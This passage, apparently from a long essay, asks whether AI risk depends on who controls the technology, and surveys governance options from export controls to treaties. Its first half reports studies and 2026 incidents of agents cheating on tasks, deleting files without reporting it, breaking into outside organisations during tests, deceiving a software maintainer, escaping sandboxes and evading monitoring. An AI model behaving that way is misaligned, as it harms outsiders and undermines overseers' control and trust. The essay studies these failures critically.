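Companies have replaced those models since then, and later tests cover more of what AI agents do at work. Kouremetis (2026, *Every Model Cheats*) tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. With ordinary instructions, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity test, found far less cheating, such as in 3.4% of successful attempts, so the measured rate also depends on how closely auditors check.

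Nearly every model cheated, but the person running the test could prevent about three-quarters of the cheating by changing a few sentences in the instructions. When the clearest and strictest instructions told the models not to cheat, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% on the study's measure, although eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so a few extra cases could be chance.

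In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of leading models. It includes a test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

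Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so the strong claim would be clearly false if it were about cheating instead of catastrophe.

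The developer explains only part of the difference, though. Faisal reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. The figures are also imprecise. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly lie between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the gap between it and OpenAI's best model may be smaller than it looks.

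The ranking of developers depends on the test. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the models that resisted it best. Attacks on it succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. A developer can therefore reduce the risk from one route to catastrophe while neglecting another.

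Even the better scores leave substantial risk. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get past the safeguards against biological misuse succeeds 2.9% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 with Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may learn from failures and a company may close the account. Making a weapon also takes much more than getting an answer. But OpenAI's advantage would delay a persistent attacker by only a few more attempts.

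A company with a low cheating rate can also have many failures if its agents do many tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents did a million tasks a day and cheated on 0.8% of them. They would cheat 8,000 times a day. A company whose agents cheated on 62.8% of tasks would reach that number with about 12,700 tasks a day. Ordinary tasks probably give agents less reason to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, so the real numbers should be lower, but the most careful developer could still cause more harm than a careless one that few people use.

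### AISI's 122 test runs

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

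The share of runs in which something went wrong is a fairer comparison than those totals, because Mythos 5 had more runs and some runs contained several actions. The totals make Anthropic's model look more than eight times worse than OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
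| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to go beyond the test, a split at least as uneven as nine runs to one would occur about 2% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if the runs were independent. But later agents found and used messages and accounts that one agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Mythos 5 may well be more prone to this behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than the split suggests.

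The other five models averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have roughly a one in eight chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving, so the test can't show that any one of the five misbehaves less often. Some of them may also have been too weak to attempt anything so elaborate, in which case their clean record would be little evidence of how carefully their developers had trained them.

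### Systems that reached outside organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

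Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

Systems from Meta and Google also reached outside organisations during tests. The same contractor had a part in both cases.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent organisation disclosed further problems with the two leading companies' models on the same day as AISI.

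None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, but they provide some evidence about the controllers' competence. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI, the controller, confirmed its involvement. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, but its agents had by then been misbehaving for three days, since 25 July. In each case, a capable organisation failed to monitor its system closely enough.

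The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company searches. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity after the July attack and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that has never done such a review may have no known incidents because it hasn't looked. As with nuclear states, the companies that publish the most can look the most dangerous.

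### Shared technology or shared test arrangements

Similar failures at several companies have two likely explanations. One is that leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways and reward them for finishing difficult tasks, which may teach all the models to persist when they should stop. The other is that the tests are alike, because testers tend to set hard problems and relax the usual safeguards to see what a model can do.

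The arrangements clearly mattered. One mistake by a contractor could affect several customers, so the Meta and Google cases may be little more than one piece of evidence. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. AISI had deliberately left its agents connected to the internet and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some instructions led agents to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models still in development may not have finished their safety training, so they can behave differently from the products customers use.

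The arrangements are probably not the whole explanation. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went beyond the test even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The July attack also began differently, because OpenAI had meant its agents to work offline, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access from the start.

The *International AI Safety Report*'s three conditions for severe loss of control help combine the two explanations. The systems already had the capability to attack outsiders, and their training seems to have given them some propensity to do so when a task was hard. The open connection in the test setup gave them the opportunity. Either a locked-down connection or a more restrained model might alone have prevented the attacks.

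A controller can often remove an opportunity with fairly little effort. AISI is now tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The report appeared in July, so it probably doesn't cover most of the cases described here, but AISI's account of its own mistakes fits that conclusion well.

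The incidents are weak evidence for premise 2 to the extent that poor arrangements caused them, since a more careful operator could have avoided them. Removing the propensity to cheat is harder, because nearly all the models in Kouremetis' study cheated, and instructions reduced the cheating without ending it. Companies also cannot keep their systems isolated forever if they want to sell them.

### How the companies responded

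OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped all training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents test its defences. The agents found ways out of their restricted environments, and the company says it closed these gaps. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

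OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety documentation for the next version.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. The delay may have helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the later model improved without a score for the shelved one. A low score can also be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, which the Singapore Consensus treats as a serious problem for safety testing.

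Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted cyber tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

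These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic view of the race, that a company with close rivals can't be cautious at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all paused without waiting for an agreement. But the pauses were short. Even Greenblatt's Plan C is based on two to nine months of safety work. OpenAI spent 11 days, mainly on making its systems harder for models to escape from, which does little to change what the models would do if they got out.

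Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Outside oversight may improve, since thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows at least some form of embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan.

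### The AI Safety Index

Incidents and tests show only what somebody happened to observe. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Max Tegmark, tries to judge companies' safety practices as a whole. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators such as the quality of a company's risk assessments and its protection for whistleblowers. The grades are averages of the experts' marks, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

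| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The overall scores differ by a factor of eight, so these experts think some developers behave much better than others. A company's country is a poor guide to its grade. The four highest-ranked companies are all American or American-owned, but so is xAI, which failed along with a Chinese company and a French one. Anyone who wants the safest developer to win would therefore have to compare individual companies, because an American winner could be Anthropic or xAI.

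The marks are much closer together for existential safety, the area that matters most for human survival, than for ordinary good practice. Existential safety covers how well companies are preparing for loss of control and similar dangers. No company got better than a D+ in this area, and six of the nine failed. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive work, such as Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its systems, but judged it entirely inadequate. They also objected that detecting a dangerous system does not prevent it from doing harm.

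That is close to the floor claim, but it is a judgement about preparation, not an estimate of probability. A company could get a low mark because its plans are poor or because it keeps good plans secret. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four lowest-ranked companies, did not answer the institute's survey. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, but silence could also lower a company's grade directly, since the experts had less information and one of the six areas was information sharing.

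The grades don't predict the test results very well either. Anthropic came first even though its Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the trouble in AISI's runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from third-placed Google DeepMind, had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. This is partly because Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the July incidents and before some of these models appeared. The Index also measures whether a company follows expert recommendations, and nobody has yet shown how much following them reduces the danger.

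### A developer that is trying its best

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked for OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who stayed at Anthropic, replied in a post that Smith (2026) reproduces in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to find one.

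If Hubinger is right, the company with the best safety grade has good intentions but lacks the knowledge it needs. Replacing its leaders with better people would not supply that knowledge, and neither would moving the project to another company, unless someone there already had it. His statement is therefore better evidence for premise 2 than a scandal at a careless company would be.

Hubinger's view is one employee's opinion. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more hopeful about what the right choices could achieve. The two views may be compatible if the right choices include waiting until somebody has a plan. Hubinger also said "not yet", which leaves open that Anthropic could find a plan with more time. His estimate is not unusual among AI researchers. Smith cites a 2024 survey of thousands of them in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% to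 10%, depending on the wording, and the average was between 15% and 20%.

### Controllers that nobody can test yet

Researchers could use small accidents to estimate the risk from flu laboratories, but nobody has a similar calculation for AI. A model that cheats on 4% of tasks might be harmless for decades, but the same tendency in a much more capable system might be fatal the first time. Some evidence suggests that small failures matter. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. But the research concerns what kind of system training produces, and it can't be used to calculate a yearly chance of catastrophe.

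The comparisons also cover a narrow range of controllers. All nine companies in the Index compete with one another to develop AI. They use similar methods, and researchers such as Coxon move between them. Similar failures at several of these companies could therefore come from the technology or from the conditions the companies share.

A public laboratory with no products to sell, or an international project with ten years to spend on safety, might avoid failures that every present company has had. But it might also run into the same alignment problem and have nobody to learn from. No such organisation has built a leading AI model, so there is none for AISI and Gray Swan to test.

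## What the answer means for treating AI as a species-level risk and for governance

No public laboratory or international project has yet shown whether it could build advanced AI more safely than today's companies, but governments have to regulate the companies that exist. Their policy should depend partly on what kind of danger AI poses. A government that fears only its rival's AI will try to keep the technology from that rival, while one that fears every developer's AI, including its own, has a reason to restrain all developers.

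### What makes a risk species-level

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the statement as evidence of a broad consensus that misaligned AI is a serious threat. But the statement doesn't mention misalignment, so someone could have signed it because they feared a different problem, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

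A technology is a species-level risk in the full sense if it could cause extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, if the harm would reach its operator and the operator's allies, and if choosing a better operator would not remove the danger. For example, a pistol on a submarine threatens everyone except the person holding it, so the crew can deal with the danger by choosing carefully who keeps the key to the gun locker. But if a battery leaks chlorine gas, the captain is in as much danger as everyone else on board, and replacing the captain would not make the gas safe to breathe.

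If the floor claim is true of superintelligence, and the catastrophe is extinction, AI meets all three conditions. If a good holder would remove the danger, AI is better described as a security or political risk, even if it could kill many people. A dictator who used obedient drones to conquer half a continent might kill millions, but the remedy would be to keep such drones away from dictators.

Permanent worldwide tyranny is hard to classify. It would take away nearly everyone's power over the future, but the ruler would benefit, and a better ruler would not impose it. It seems best to call it a political risk with a species-level outcome. Nielsen's doomsday cultist is hard to classify for the opposite reason. The danger seems to depend on the holder, because almost any other holder would leave the virus in the freezer. But if the recipe is cheap and public, nobody can choose who has it,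 and the relevant risk comes from everyone who could follow it.

Whether AI is a species-level risk matters for governance because it affects whether rivals have a common interest. Each country can protect itself by getting ahead if AI endangers only the country that falls behind. But if AI endangers the winner as well, as Tegmark argues, even enemies gain from each other's restraint.

### What official assessments say

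The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped produce, is the closest thing to an agreed international assessment. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, including China, the United States' main rival. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a kind of malfunction, report that experts disagree sharply about its likelihood, and make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early could entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave people unprotected. The dilemma is getting worse because more models can now detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

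Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a safety framework released that month under the guidance of China's internet regulator said that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that a new principle in the framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

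*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, went further on 16 November 2026, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning describes a species-level risk, since owning the AI would not protect China from it. But some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for slowing down.

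Other Chinese officials describe a different danger. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks from AI, including threats to the security of China's political system. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* adds that his greatest concern was that "hostile forces" might use AI to spread rumours and divide society. These are security and political risks by the test above, and a country can reduce them by having better AI than its enemies. A government that holds both views therefore has reasons both to cooperate with its rivals and to race them.

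A July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website combines the two. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong (钟, 2026) compared the agents that broke into Hugging Face to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong accepted that loss of control is a real risk but denied that people should refuse to develop AI. Zhong blamed the American habit of leaving AI to the market and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it discourages innovation. In Zhong's view, the danger is real for everyone, but its size depends on how a country manages its companies.

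Not everyone in China wants to keep up the pace. In a China Daily interview headlined "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should be the top priority.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories to suit them. People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm, as in hospitals and power stations, and this gives them time to find and correct its faults.

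Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence by itself brings power. A clever system can do only what its access allows, and people can restrict that access, monitor the system and install fail-safes, as they do with other machines. These safeguards don't require the system to have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore deny premise 2, because they think ordinary operators using ordinary safeguards can keep the risk acceptable. They also think estimates of the chance of extinction have too weak a basis to guide policy.

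Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures even if AI can do harm. If governments allowed only a few licensed companies to have powerful AI, those companies would gain a lot of power, and a flaw in one widely used system could affect everybody. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving the software that blocks fraudulent emails instead of trying to build a model that can't be used to write them.

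Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, have since narrowed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon. In November 2025 they published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that existing AI is a normal technology but that strong AGI would not be if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not yet control critical systems. They still disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is coming soon and how quickly it could affect the world if it arrived.

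The main weakness in the normal-technology view is that slow adoption protects people only from systems that can't do harm until they are adopted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved had not been released. A company that uses AI to design better AI also doesn't have to wait for hospitals and insurers to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the test was poorly set up, and that better containment is the kind of remedy they recommend. Their view would be much harder to defend if systems kept escaping from environments that competent people had secured.

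### If the holder decides the outcome

Each answer to the question about controllers supports a different kind of policy.

| What the risk mainly depends on | What policy has to change | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology | Who can get it, and who can check them | Nonproliferation, export controls, licences, limits on leaders |
| How developers behave | How carefully they work | Standards, audits, liability |
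| The technology, because even the best holder's risk is too high | Whether anyone builds it | Prohibition or delay |
| Competition | How fast rivals make each other go | Agreements on pace |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known rule that distinguishes between holders of a technology. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. These five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, while the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The five qualified because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of their character or how careful their engineers were. China qualified by a little over two years, although many Western officials regarded it as a very dangerous holder.

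The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, forbids all its members to possess the weapons, whatever their governments are like. It puts Ban's slogan into law and avoids the double standard that Gusterson criticised. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. The older treaty is less fair, but it probably helped to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons, which is useful whether the danger comes from the holders or from the weapons themselves.

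Export controls apply the same idea to AI. A chip works the same way in China as in the United States, so restricting its sale makes sense only if it matters who uses it. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called the decision "nuts". The article argues that the critics' case depends on superintelligence being near. If it is far off, it says, controls mostly deprive American companies of their largest foreign market. That conditional claim is reasonable, but the article's evidence that AI progress had plateaued is out of date.

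The American government has not settled the matter. According to an account published by Fudan University in Shanghai, Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed in May 2026 that China could buy certain chips, then said it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could copy and use to overtake the United States. That month, Anthropic warned that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months by exploiting loopholes, renting chips abroad and training their models on the outputs of American models.

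Rivals may find it easier to agree on keeping AI from people they both fear. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in London and signed a joint statement warning that groups with little technical skill might within a year acquire some cyberattack methods that only states now have (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026, *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*). The United States and the Soviet Union similarly supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

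Nonproliferation can also hinder victims, though, because the restrictions that would hinder a criminal apply to them too. The Straits Times reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. But a government can't recall an open-weight model that is later found to be dangerous.

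People who think the outcome depends on who holds the technology also need checks on holders in their own country. A licence can exclude an unsuitable company, but it doesn't restrain the government that issues it, so the safeguards against coups that Davidson and colleagues propose apply to presidents as well as companies.

### If conduct changes the odds

If careful work makes a large difference to the risk, governments should want every developer to work carefully, whoever owns it. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach with the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 similarly concerns developers'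 safety practices rather than their nationality or aims.

The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most of what they promised remained voluntary. Such promises are weakest when a rival is close behind, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause.

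Standards are also limited by what engineers know. An inspector can check that a bridge has enough steel because engineers have worked out how much it needs. If Hubinger is right that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, no standard can require developers to follow one. A regulator could refuse permission until somebody produced a convincing plan, but that standard would work as a ban.

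American law already has a test that resembles the floor claim. Usually a person who harms somebody by accident has to pay only if they were careless. But if the harm came from an "abnormally dangerous" activity, they are strictly liable, which means they have to pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

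*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) illustrates the first condition. A railway tank car leaked a toxic and flammable chemical near Chicago, and the railway wanted the manufacturer that had shipped it to be held strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner refused because the chemical doesn't corrode a sound tank, so somebody's carelessness probably caused the leak, and negligence law already gives people a reason to be careful. He explained that strict liability is useful when care is not enough, because it gives people a reason to do the dangerous thing less often, somewhere else, or not at all.

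The legal test is easier to satisfy than the floor claim. It requires only that serious risk remain after reasonable care, whereas the floor claim requires that the risk remain unacceptable even under the safest available controller. The consequence of meeting the legal test is also milder, since a quarry owner may keep blasting as long as he pays for any damage to his neighbours' windows.

Whether a court would apply it to AI is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, which sounds like common usage. Only a few companies train such systems, but the *Restatement*'s commentary treats power lines as common even though one company may run them all, because they reach almost every home. A court might reasonably decide that using a chatbot is common and that training an unreleased model to find security flaws is not.

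Liability works badly for the largest harms, since a bankrupt company can't pay for a pandemic and nobody could sue after an extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the same kind of failure might have been far worse. As an invented example, suppose a system has one chance in 10,000 of causing $10 trillion of harm that nobody could pay for, and one chance in ten of causing a small accident through the same flaw. The expected unpayable harm is $1 billion. To make the developer take that into account, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the small accident.

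This would make a developer think hard before releasing the system. But the court would need to estimate the probability of the larger disaster, and no expert witness has a reliable estimate. A developer who believed the risk was tiny might also release the system anyway, expecting never to pay.

### If the floor is too high

People who accept the floor claim want to prevent anyone from building the technology, at least for now. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because nearly every state has joined it and it gives none special rights. Members may not develop or stockpile germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

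The convention has no inspectors, however. The Soviet Union was one of its three main sponsors, but ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed bad meat. So the convention may have reduced the number of holders without stopping one of the most dangerous, and a ban that fails in this way could be worse than no ban.

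Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's governance team, therefore put verification at the centre of their draft agreement on superintelligence. The agreement would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely and vastly less deadly. They don't rely on MIRI's own estimate, which puts the chance above 90%.

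The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP of computing. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer could not have trained it under these rules. People could keep using existing models.

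Suppose an AI chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a good 2023 chip could manage. A thousand of them would reach the upper limit in about 23 days, and a single server with eight would reach the lower limit in about 29 days. The monitors would therefore have to track fairly small groups of chips as well as giant data centres.

Intelligence agencies and police would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and inspections. The owners would then move the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether they were running old models or training new ones. New chips would be easier to track because only a few factories can make them. The agreement would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and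 protect whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects.

Research is banned because a fixed limit on computing gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after ten years a run at the upper limit could produce a system that would take about 10^27 FLOP today. The monitors would have to keep lowering the limit or stop researchers from finding better methods, which is difficult because ideas are much harder to monitor than chips.

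Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that under their plan people would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn industrial secrets. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months, and that a pause by only those two countries would probably gain a couple of years. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they accept that the political will does not yet exist.

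There are a few signs of political support for restricting advanced AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Support from one member of Congress is far less than a treaty would need. The scientists who gave up work on mirror life had an easier task, because no company had yet invested much in it.

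### If competition drives the risk

If developers take risks mainly because their rivals do, a government needs to get the rivals to slow down together, but it doesn't need to ban the technology or replace its controllers. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, describes how the United States and China might do this. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

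Plan A lets countries build many more data centres while slowing improvements in the underlying methods, and it requires developers to publish their ideas. One commenter thought that allowing publication would be fatal, because somebody would probably discover a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and by then it would be too late to stop anyone. He wanted to restrict research to people with security clearance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

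Another commenter objected that secrecy would also make cheating easier. If only American and Chinese officials knew an efficient method, either government could use it in a hidden project, and neither could be sure that the other had not. The deal would then last only if both feared superintelligence too much to build it even in secret. That condition is hard to meet, but it would be easier if both governments truly believed that superintelligence was a species-level risk.

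Other supporters of a slowdown would limit the number of chips instead. One who worked on the scenario thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. It would also avoid a danger in Plan A, where more computing power would increase the possible effect of a sudden improvement in methods. The AI Futures Project includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, and says it might even be better than Plan A.

Real negotiations have covered much less. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, although Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said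 on 20 November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail. The two presidents are due to meet again in December.

None of these measures would slow anyone down. An alert system could prevent a serious structural danger, that one country mistakes the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, and shared tests might make developers more careful. But in September China rejected American calls to slow down, and there is little sign of a change. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* mocked an American prediction that China would get scared and restrain its own companies.

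### Who would control the enforcers

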